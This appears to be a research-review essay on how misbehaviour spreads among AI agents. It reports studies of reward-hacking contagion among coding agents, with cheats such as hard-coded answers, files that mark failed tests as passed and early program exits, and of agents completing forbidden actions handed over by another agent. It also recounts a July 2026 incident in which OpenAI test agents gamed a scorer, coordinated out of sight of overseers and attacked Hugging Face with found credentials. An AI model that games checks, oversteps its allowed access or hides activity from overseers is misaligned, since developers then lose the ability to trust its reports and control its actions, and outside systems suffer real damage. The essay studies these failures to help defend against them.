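A warning worded this way could also block messages that should spread. Suppose an agent discovers that a password has leaked and asks every teammate to stop using it and tell the others. This request has the same form as the ones the agents were warned to refuse. Agents already have trouble listening to a lone colleague who knows something important. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents had to choose between two options, and the facts that favoured the better one were scattered among them. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models 17% to 36%.

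Papadopoulos and colleagues regard mind viruses as a real but currently limited threat. Their agents started in empty workspaces, had plenty of time to talk and could rewrite their own standing instructions, which made it easier for the viruses to spread than it might be elsewhere. In a team that shares one computer, an attacker who controls one agent can already reach everything on the machine and has little need to convert the others. The researchers expect the threat to grow if companies give different agents access to different systems, because an attacker might then have to go through other agents to reach an important one.

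### Changes that nobody asks for

An agent may also change its behaviour in response to how its companions act, without being asked to. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in over 3,500 games between three language models. In each of five rounds, the players talked briefly and then chose whether to cooperate with each opponent or exploit it. In a typical version, two players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if neither did. If one exploited a cooperative opponent, it earned 5 and the opponent earned nothing.

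The researchers tracked an ordinary player, told only to compete and follow the rules. In some games, the other two players had the same instructions. In the mixed games, one was told to value cooperation and the other to win by any means, including lying. Before and after each game, the ordinary player answered yes-or-no questions about its character, including four sets on antisocial traits such as manipulativeness. The table gives the average change in the share of antisocial answers across the four sets, in percentage points. The last two columns cover mixed games in which the researchers gave the players a reminder before every move.

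| Model | All players ordinary | One malicious, one kind | Mixed, instructions repeated | Mixed, instructions and own traits repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +11 | +35 | +42 | +10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +14 | +23 | +34 | −3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +2 | +3 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −8 | −7 | +9 | −16 |

The first two columns effectively compare the group with and without an altered agent. The malicious player had a large effect on Llama and a smaller one on DeepSeek, but both had already become more antisocial among ordinary players, so the competition itself accounts for part of the change. The other two models behaved much the same whichever players they were with. The comparison is imperfect because the mixed games also added a kind player, which may have hidden some of the malicious player's effect.

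Repeating the original instructions usually made matters worse. They described the agent as a competitive game player and did not mention kindness, which the models had shown unprompted before the game. Chang and colleagues therefore used the first set of answers to find traits the model already had, such as agreeableness, and reminded it of those traits along with its instructions. This worked better than repeating the instructions alone in 33 of 40 comparisons.

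These changes are in questionnaire answers given at the end of a short competitive game, and a model that calls itself manipulative there might still do its next coding task properly. The ordinary player never went on to join a new group, so the games measure direct influence but don't test whether that player would influence others in turn. The malicious player did not need to ask anyone to adopt a cause or pass it on, so a warning against self-spreading requests would not have applied.

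## One planted cheat in networks of coding agents

Coding agents read each other's messages and finished programs. When a program passes its tests by a forbidden trick, the next agent to read it may use the same trick, even if no teammate has asked it to. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, all preregistered, meaning that Vaid recorded each one's design and predictions before running it. The experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in.

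### A task with no honest way to pass

The problems came from ImpossibleBench, a collection of programming tasks in which one of the visible tests expects a wrong answer. As a much easier example than the real problems, suppose the task is to add up a list of numbers, and a test expects 2 and 3 to make 6. An honest agent can submit a correct program, which fails that test, or write "ABORT" and report the fault. A cheating agent adds a line that returns 6 whenever the input is 2 and 3. The instructions in every experiment forbade such special cases and tampering with the tests.

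In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. A program labelled each entry "accepted" if the code passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it failed. Since correct code always failed the faulty test, only cheating code could be labelled "accepted".

Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had nobody to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

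| Setting, with no cheat in view | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 7% | 44% |
| Agents in a team | 6% | 33% |

The four figures come from three experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The sentence clearly mattered, but working in a team made no obvious difference by itself. These first cheats came from agents that all had the same model and instructions, so an investigator would have no altered agent to find.

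### What one accepted cheat did

In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This gap may exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat would probably lead its teammates to cheat anyway. Vaid therefore ran further experiments with prepared records, so that agents in different conditions worked on the same problems but saw different numbers of cheats.

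| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first cheat had by far the largest effect. Larger shoals of sticklebacks ignored one replica leader and followed two, but a single cheat was enough to influence these agents. The high starting figure for gpt-5.6-luna matches its response to the acceptance sentence, so even the agents in the first column were not working under neutral conditions.

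Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When Vaid showed it an accepted cheat, all 84 of its agents reported the faulty test. The other five commercial models, all from OpenAI, each cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, as did two small open models.

### Changing only the label

To test the label's effect, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only the text around it. Agents copied the cheat much more often when it was labelled "accepted" than when it was labelled "rejected" or had no label, but most still copied the rejected cheat. When Vaid added a note under the accepted cheat that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

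The acceptance sentence and the label could each have an effect, so Vaid also removed them one at a time. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna, with 84 agents in each row. The last row comes from a separate experiment.

| Text around the cheat | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Acceptance sentence and "accepted" label | 96% |
| Acceptance sentence only | 88% |
| "Accepted" label only | 81% |
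| Neither | 64% |

Agents that saw the cheat with neither the sentence nor the label still cheated about ten times as often as agents that had seen no cheat. Approval therefore increased copying but was not necessary for it.

Vaid next replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer, which read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that saw these cheats in the record, 34% still cheated. A reviewer that catches nearly every cheat can keep bad code out of the finished product, but other agents can still learn from rejected code that stays in the shared record. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected code would help, since none of the 17 experiments tested this.

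### Permission or know-how

An agent that sees an accepted cheat could infer that the team tolerates cheating. It could also learn how to pass a test that it could not pass honestly. Vaid favours permission as the main explanation for the label's effect and presents know-how as a second influence.

The best evidence for permission is that the acceptance sentence raised cheating to 44% among lone agents that had seen no example. Lack of skill can't have held the others back, because a model that can attempt hard programming problems can easily return a fixed answer for a particular input. In their written reasoning, agents often gave the acceptance as their reason for copying, though such reasoning does not always reflect the real cause of a model's behaviour.

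Vaid also looked inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, for a pattern of activity associated with being told that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 is the level for an agent working alone and 1 is the level after explicit permission, the activity measured 0.49 with an accepted cheat and 0.35 with an unlabelled one. The margins of error overlap widely, so this adds little to the evidence that an accepted cheat acts as permission.

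The know-how explanation more easily accounts for why agents copied cheats that had no label or had been rejected. A lone agent also cheated more often after seeing a working cheat with no author's name, in 12 of 60 cases instead of 4. Saying that the code came from an accepted teammate did not raise the rate further, which fits poorly with the permission explanation. The style of the code also mattered. Agents copied 48 of 84 cheats written by other agents but only 11 of 84 written by the experimenters. Neither explanation predicts such a large gap.

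Some agents may also have believed the test was correct. When the record included a note that the test was faulty, the share of gpt-4.1 agents that passed it fell from 86% to 44%, and the share of gpt-5.6-terra agents fell from 61% to 32%. An agent that knowingly cheats to get its work accepted has no obvious reason to stop when it learns that the test is faulty. The share fell less for gpt-5.6-luna, from 95% to 81%.

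### What an honest teammate could do

When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, a warning from one honest agent in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. The warning named the faulty test and repeated the rule. A message from the cheater recommending its method had no effect, possibly because the other agents could already see the method in the code.

The warning had to come before the record showed the cheat as accepted. After that, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Placement also mattered, since a similar warning that an honest agent left in the record above its own code made almost no difference (78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 without it).

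A second warning reduced cheating further. When the records of six teammates included one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. The one robot that had seen the closed wing had no such influence, because the others received only its number and discarded it as extreme. A written warning gives the other agents a reason they can check against their task.

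### Twelve networks of 256 agents

In most of these experiments, the cheating teammate was only text in a file, and each agent that read it was the end of the line. To see whether cheating would travel further, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Every agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the round before. None of the code had a label. Each network contained:

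- one planted agent that cheated in every round
- 64 planted honest agents that always submitted correct code
- 191 live agents that decided for themselves

The honest agents stayed silent in some networks and posted warnings about the faulty test in others. Vaid also varied how the agents were linked. In a clustered network, Vaid arranged the agents on a grid, so an agent's neighbours were mostly linked to one another. In a random network, Vaid reshuffled the links, so an agent's neighbours were seldom linked to one another.

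On the first of two problems, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of live agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents gave warnings, the share at that later point was 12%. Cheating reached 34% of agents in random networks and 26% in clustered ones. Random links should help a cheat spread if seeing one example is enough for an agent to copy it, because each new cheater shows its code to agents that have not yet seen a cheat. In a clustered network, many of the new cheater's neighbours have already seen one.

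On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, although each network again had its planted cheater. The 3,055 appear to be about 764 agents in four networks, counted in each of four rounds. If so, the first problem had four silent networks and four with warnings, with only two silent networks of each topology. Vaid notes that the design had little power to detect a difference between topologies.

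After a cheater was planted in the network, 30% cheating followed on one problem and none on another, so a planted cheater's effect is not fixed. Two problems are too few to tell which result is more typical.

### How much the planted cheater caused

Every network had a planted cheater, so the experiment has no control run of the same network with an honest agent in the cheater's place. Vaid's figures show that much of the cheating must have started with other agents.

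In the first round, about 21 of a network's live agents (11%) cheated. Only the planted cheater's six neighbours could have seen its code by then, so at least 15 of the 21 cheated without having seen a cheat.

Distance also limits the planted cheater's influence, because a cheat can travel only one link per round. On the grid, 60 positions lie within four links of the planted cheater, and live agents would fill about 45 of them. If all of these agents had cheated by the last round, they would have made up 24% of the live agents, less than the 26% reported for clustered networks. Only 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, and at that rate the planted cheater could account for cheating by about 10% of the live agents.

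Something else was prompting agents to cheat, probably the sight of honest teammates failing. In a separate experiment by Vaid, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none did in a team of the same size with an empty record. The networks were full of honest code that had failed. Agents that saw it may have concluded that honest work would not pass, which would be enough to produce the 11% in the first round.

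Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated far more often than the others, only 2% of which cheated. However, the 2% appears to include the networks on the second problem, where nobody cheated, while nearly all the agents with cheating neighbours were on the first problem. Among agents that had seen no cheat, about 8% cheated in the first round of the first problem.

The prepared records are much better evidence than the networks that agents copy cheats, because with the records Vaid controlled what each agent saw. Copying probably also contributed to the growth from 11% to 30% in the networks. But the planted cheater may have been just one of many sources, and a network without it might have reached a similar level.

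### Cheating again on the next problem

In another experiment, each agent worked on two problems in turn in the same conversation, and the record for the second was empty. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record was also empty. The zero on the second network problem does not contradict this, because each network agent worked on only one problem and had nothing to carry over.

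When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The habit therefore seems to depend mostly on the full conversation, which contains the earlier cheat and usually the agent's own copy of it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a similar pattern in five models that could keep a memory between text-based games. Once a model had started to cheat, it tended to cheat again. Clearing an agent's context between tasks may so remove much of a bad example's influence, as long as the agent's notes do not recommend the trick.

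### Cheats that outlast the first cheater

Vaid's cheats came from ordinary models under pressure from an impossible task. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) instead used models altered by training. They trained small open models on tens of thousands of invented documents describing ways to fool a test program, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for passing tests. One model learned to submit an extra configuration file that made failed tests count as passed. Another learned to end the program before any test could fail.

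Hu and colleagues then gave 14 unaltered models a few of these agents' passing programs as examples before each new task. With five examples from the first cheater, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 74% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 73%, Claude Opus 5 in 16% and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%. In control runs, where the source agents had received only the documents or only the reinforcement learning, cheating stayed at about 2% or less in every model. This comparison, which Vaid's networks lack, links the spread to the change in the source agent.

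The results seem to conflict with Vaid's, where OpenAI's models copied readily and Claude did not, but the two studies did not test copying in any of the same models, and their tasks were quite different. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against cheating and an approved way to give up. Hu and colleagues gave their agents no such rule and told them that the test program would load any extra files automatically, which may have made the configuration file look legitimate. Models from the same company also differed greatly, as the two versions of Opus show. A buyer can't infer from either ranking which company's next model will resist copying.

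GPT-5.5's score also depended on testing only its first attempt. When that attempt failed and the model received the error report, it cheated in 15% of cases after three examples and in 25% after ten.

#### Six agents in a row

Hu and colleagues also tested whether cheating spreads beyond the agents that read the altered agent's programs directly. In chains of six agents running the same model, the first read the altered agent's programs, and each later agent read only the previous agent's passing programs. Honest solutions gradually replaced the cheats on the full set of problems, but cheating often persisted on problems that a model usually failed to solve honestly. On those problems, the early-exit trick became more common along the chain with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

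The code changed as it passed from agent to agent. Later Gemini agents hid the exit inside normal-looking programs and added comments to justify it, which an AI judge rated as increasingly persuasive. Another model, Qwen3-235B, cheated in 67% of its submissions when shown examples from the end of the chain, compared with 12% when shown examples from the original cheater. The causes in the mind-virus chains usually became weaker or vaguer as agents retold them, but here only programs that had passed the tests moved on, which filtered out versions of the trick that no longer worked.

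An altered agent could also gain influence without persuading other agents. In a further experiment, a coordinating agent assigned each task to one of four coders based on their past work and test results. Several coordinators chose the cheater more often than they chose an unaltered version of the same model, presumably because the cheater passed more tests. If a team shared code and assigned work this way, its altered member would get more tasks and so produce more examples for the others to copy.

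Two other 2026 studies found cheating in groups of agents. According to Vaid, Muralimohan and colleagues, like Hu and colleagues, induced one agent to cheat and then studied how the cheating spread. Paglieri and colleagues observed agents that reported a cheat to the rest of their group but had no tools to stop it spreading. Vaid's experiments suggest that timing was part of these agents' problem, since warnings largely failed once the system had accepted a cheat.

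### Finishing what another agent started

The agents in these studies saw a cheat in finished work and had to produce their own. An agent that takes over a half-finished task may need to do much less, because the previous agent has already planned the violation and prepared the next step. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this with RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 simulated office and technical tasks built at the Chinese company Tencent.

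In each task, an agent can make two checks, which reveal a pending item and the reason why policy forbids a certain action. It can then take the forbidden action or resolve the matter safely. In a refund case, for example, the agent might pay the refund against the rules or close the request properly. A log outside the agent's control records what it actually does. Wu and colleagues ran every task in three ways:

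1. Normal: the agent receives a legitimate request.
2. Direct: the agent receives a request for the forbidden action.
3. Inherited: the agent receives a history in which that request has already been made, both checks are complete and the command for the forbidden action is waiting to run. The new message is only "Continue".

A version of Alibaba's Qwen model with weakened safeguards wrote the histories. The percentages below are the share of tasks in which the tested agent took the forbidden action.

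| Model | Normal | Direct | Inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The gap between 0–5% on normal tasks and 40–95% on inherited ones combines the effect of a harmful request with the effect of inheriting the work. Comparing the inherited tasks with direct requests isolates the effect of inheritance. Qwen complied with almost every direct request, so inheritance added only five points. It added 30 to 45 points for the other three models, which refused many requests to start a violation but completed the same violation when another agent seemed to have begun it.

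#### The prepared command

Wu and colleagues cut some of the histories short to see which part had this effect. DeepSeek never took the forbidden action after a partial history, even when it had about three-quarters of the text. With the whole history, including the waiting command, it did so in 85% of tasks. GLM-5.3 Flash took the action after six of 60 partial histories, all of them among the 22 that happened to end with a complete command. The other 38 broke off in the middle of reasoning or ordinary text.

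A prepared command therefore seems to matter more than a long argument for the action. The agent may take the command as a sign that someone has approved it, or may simply carry out the next step in a sequence. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and it did not vary the command independently of the rest of the history. In all 60 of its partial runs, DeepSeek either ran out of time or stopped without resolving the task, so its zero does not mean that it corrected the mistake.

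Whichever explanation is right, a model's refusal of a harmful request does not reliably predict what it will do with inherited work. Wu and colleagues recommend that an agent recheck its authority before acting on another agent's plan. Some of the models that Menon and colleagues used as portfolio managers had a similar weakness when they continued another model's record.

#### What the benchmark leaves open

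Each model attempted each task only once in each condition. Zero violations in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate of almost 14%, so the normal tasks can't show that these models rarely start a violation on their own. The tests also placed the unsafe history in the agent's context as if it were the agent's own past work. An agent might be more suspicious of the same plan if it arrived as a message from another agent.

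No agent in the benchmark passed the violation on, either. The benchmark measures only one handover, so it can't show whether an average violator would lead more than one other agent to violate, which is the condition for continued spread. The researchers present their account of an epidemic among agents as a hypothesis, and this susceptibility is one part of it.

Another ingredient is a path between agents. Wu and colleagues found that public software for testing AI agents did not always isolate separate test runs. Using the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a program for running coding agents, they started two runs in separate containers, which are meant to keep programs apart. One run could read a file that the other had made available over their shared network. The researchers supplied the address themselves and used no language model, so they showed only that such a path existed. They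 had looked for one because OpenAI agents with separate tasks had found a way to communicate during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

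## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where researchers and companies share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on the company. They ran their own code in 41 places in Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this, and OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, so the incident is a good test of whether a change in one agent's goal can explain what a large group does.

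Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One was OpenAI's own technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), studied the agents' messages and written reasoning. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

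### Exercises with no honest solution

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security exercises. In each one, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The instructions ruled out any other route. But some weaknesses do not give an attacker enough control to reach the flag, and ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is true of 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the exercises (22%) despite many attempts, which also suggests that some cannot be solved by the permitted route.

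An agent can pass a solvable exercise by following the instructions, but it can pass an unsolvable one only by cheating. An agent that keeps trying may therefore shift its goal from "retrieve the flag through this weakness" to "retrieve the flag", and then to "get the scorer to accept my flag". The model that invented a summary for an empty file had made a similar shift.

Strong evidence suggests that unsolvable exercises led the agents to talk to one another. OpenAI found that 93% of the exercises the agents discussed came from the 22% that no model had solved. An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the discussion if OpenAI had allowed them more reasoning, which gave them more time to look for other routes after the intended one had failed.

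The agents took the last step, from retrieving the flag to satisfying the scorer, because of a mistake. Within hours of making contact, they had found a way to produce the correct flag for any exercise. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent the next few days trying to fool that check. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags.

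A changed objective and a false belief thus both contributed to the attack. If the agents had known how OpenAI scored the exercises, they would probably still have cheated, but most would have had much less reason to attack anyone.

### From a request for help to an attack

The main events, in Coordinated Universal Time, were:

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI starts a new round of tests, which grows to tens of thousands of agents |
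| 8 July, about 16:00 | Agents begin to use a first, small message board |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent unaware of that board opens what becomes the main one |
| 9 July, morning | A second agent with the same exercise arrives and starts to coordinate others |
| 10 July, 09:40 | An agent posts Hugging Face login credentials that it has found online |
| 11 July, 04:40 | The same agent gets a Hugging Face server to reveal private data, and hundreds of others join in |
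| 11 July, 16:00 | Another agent runs its own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July, 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop running at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |

The agent that opened the main board had concluded that its exercise was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

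Even so, most of the agents in the tests never used the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that used it were at most 6% of them. If OpenAI also handed out the exercises evenly, at least 6,000 agents had one with no honest solution, and at most one in five of those used the board. An impossible exercise made an agent much more likely to take part but was not enough by itself.

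### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier attempts at similar exercises, and that these would show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. Most of these agents had several reasons for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
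|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain credentials or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The model classified the scorer as the main reason for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or records as the main reason for about 30. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The two accounts overlap, since 89 of the agents had an interest in solutions or records, and a record of an earlier attempt could help with either aim. But the investigators' explanation better fits the fact that the agents could already produce every flag. The investigators told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent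 firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that nearly all the agents' effort went into convincing the scorer that they had obtained their flags legitimately.

Many agents had no clear plan for how the attack would help. The first agent to run commands on Hugging Face's servers hoped to find hidden records of attempts at its own exercise, although another agent had already searched for such records and found none. The first agent also reasoned that it had a large budget left and could help the others.

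### How much one agent influenced the rest

The agent that opened the main board influenced the attack by giving the others a place to meet and by asking, on the morning of 9 July, whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. It asked because it had found a dataset on Hugging Face that it could not open. Wijk and colleagues trace the search for credentials to this request.

It then passed its notes to the second agent with the same exercise, which had a much larger budget. That agent became the board's best-known coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, though its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July. If 1,200 agents had shared the job equally, each would have sent less than 0.1%.

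The investigators also took a random sample of 30 agents and found that nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Some of this work came through an intermediate agent, because agents often divided up their assignments and passed parts on. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

These figures show how far the coordinator's assignments spread, but not how much difference they made. Many agents were already working on the same projects when the coordinator began organising them, and one reason it gave for doing so was that too many were duplicating each other's work. An agent that accepted an assignment might have done something similar without it.

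The coordinator also had little to do with the attack on Hugging Face. It sent some assignments once the attack was under way, then seems to have disengaged when its own idea for using the company's systems failed. Other agents directed most of the work. Only 25 of the 100 agents in the table had an assignment among their reasons for joining, so at least three-quarters apparently joined without one.

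A single discovery had a much larger effect than any coordinator. On 11 July, one agent got private data out of Hugging Face and another confirmed that the method worked. As this happened, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. The investigators looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, so their arrival there cannot explain when they joined the attack. Over 90% joined quickly, though some only briefly. They joined when they learned that the attack worked, much as Vaid's coding agents copied a cheat after seeing one pass.

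The discovery's effect on the group is good evidence that one agent can redirect hundreds, but the agent that made the discovery had the same objective as the others and had found a new way to pursue it.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own attempt but might show the others how the scoring worked. The coordinator assigned several agents to recruit volunteers, usually agents with little of their budget left. Some of the volunteers crashed or ended their own runs.

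Recruiters could be insistent. When one agent agreed to an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours, another told it that it had nothing to lose, that the result would save "hundreds", and that it should "please honor commit". The reluctant agent weighed its remaining budget against its promise and apparently went ahead.

Agents that cared only about their own scores would have had no reason to volunteer. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents freely shared what they learned, rarely asked for anything in return, and did not try to free-ride on the others' work. For some agents, then, the objective seems to have changed a second time, from passing their own exercise to helping the group pass.

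However, the sacrifice was often smaller than it looks, and agents were most generous when they thought they had little left to lose. Many volunteers had already seen their flag by a forbidden route and believed the scorer would fail them whatever they did. One agent with a very large budget hesitated, then reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own version minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged the risk to its score too high.

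#### The agent that refused

The investigators describe one agent that worked out what another agent was doing to Hugging Face, called it "malicious activity" and chose to stay out of the attack. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. One of them reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

More agents may have refused. Up to about 50 of the 533 did not join quickly, possibly for ethical reasons or because they had other work or too little budget.

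A different objection did change what another agent did. One agent wanted to e-mail the owner of a private dataset from an account it had no right to use, and asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it. The agent that objected had apparently also found the credentials and the way into Hugging Face. It was replying to a direct question before anyone had acted, whereas the agent that refused to join is not known to have warned the others.

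No agent reported the attack to a human. A search of the records of about 1,300 agents found between three and six that considered reporting it. Some of them thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it.

### Copies of one model under the same pressure

About 95% of the agents ran on a single research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the agents showed both traits in July. Most of the agents had the same weights, similar instructions and the same kind of unsolvable exercise, so many of them could arrive at the same idea independently.

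The agents had also practised such behaviour during training. OpenAI's review found that the model had earned rewards for cheating and for accessing systems outside its task. On 12 May, an agent in training that could not open a file it needed left a note asking others to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began adding their own. The rate of serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply over one of the model's training runs.

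Agents also independently invented the same things in July. The main board was the second to appear that day. On 9 July, one agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, and about five hours later another agent did the same, apparently without knowing about the first. Many messages were so compressed that humans could hardly follow them, but other agents understood them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the sender and reader were copies of the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

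Bad ideas spread more easily in a group whose members are alike. Adding agents that ran on an immune model would have slowed the mind viruses. The July group had almost no such variety, so an argument that convinced one agent was likely to convince others.

Agreement among copies is also poor evidence that they are right. A quorum protects sticklebacks from accidents because fish that err independently are seldom wrong at the same time, but two copies of a model given the same problem may both be wrong almost as often as a single copy is. The agent that continued because its peers were doing so treated hundreds of near-identical agents as if each had made its own judgement.

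### What removing the first agent would have changed

Suppose that OpenAI had shut down the agent that opened the main board just before it did so. Agents would still have had a board, because the smaller one had already existed for several hours. Even without that one, another agent would probably have opened one. If each of N agents has a small chance p of doing so independently,

*chance that at least one opens a board = 1 − (1 − p)^N*

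If each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening a board, two will open one on average, and the chance that at least one does is about 86%. Removing one agent leaves that chance at about 86%. These inputs are illustrative, but two boards did appear on 8 July.

OpenAI had already removed far more than one agent. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI paused some tests and replaced the service the agents had used to exchange notes, which erased all their messages. A new round of tests began on 7 July, and the first agents in the investigators' records started at about 21:00. By about 16:00 the next day, agents had a new message board. Erasing the messages had not changed the habits the research model had learned in training.

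Hugging Face would probably have attracted the agents' attention anyway. OpenAI reports that agents were already asking for material from the site on 8 July, before the first agent requested credentials. In May, agents in training had used other people's Hugging Face credentials to look for files.

Removing the first agent might still have changed the timing, though. A large share of the agents stopped running only about 21 hours after the discovery that let agents take private data from Hugging Face. If the first agent's absence had delayed that discovery by a day, far fewer agents might have been left to join the attack. The attack could therefore have been much smaller, even if the other agents were just as ready to attack.

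Many agents stopped on 12 July, which gives a rough idea of what removing the coordinators would do. The 11 agents that an AI model had classed as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped by early that day, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents carried on and copied Hugging Face's private code on 13 July. Because many ordinary agents stopped at the same time, nobody can say how much of the fall came from losing the coordinators.

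Material the agents left behind also still had an effect after they were gone, like the false entry on the robots' map. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material from the earlier attack in shared storage and used it to regain control of one of OpenAI's own systems.

Changes that affect every agent look more promising than removing one agent. In preliminary tests after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its public coding product could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into outside systems during ExploitGym. Stopping the whole evaluation would have worked too. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)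 reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

### What the investigators could not check

The best test would be to rerun the July evaluation with and without the first agent. Nobody has done this, and the investigators could not have tried, because OpenAI had already locked away the research model. Wijk and colleagues worked from records of about 1,300 agents, most of which OpenAI had selected because they had used the main board. These records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The investigators had no comparable records of the tens of thousands of agents that never found it, so they could not compare agents that met the group with similar agents that did not.

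The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could read only a small part of the material themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, although about 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on it. The model made mistakes that they took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They found no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out. The coordinator's 10% share is especially uncertain because it combines figures from two different ways of identifying assignments.

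OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had responded. The case for a shared cause in training therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own account, which the investigators did not check. OpenAI's timeline shows agents using improvised boards in May and June, although the company calls the incident an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events".

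Under the agreement, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that some of their editorial decisions were affected by knowing that a report like theirs might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, but they stand by their conclusions. Critics argue that an investigation is not independent if the company under investigation can limit the questions, edit the findings and decide whether to invite the investigators back.

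Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues confirm that the instructions allowed the agents to use only the intended weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The rest of the wording could matter a great deal, as the sentence about accepted code did in Vaid's experiments.
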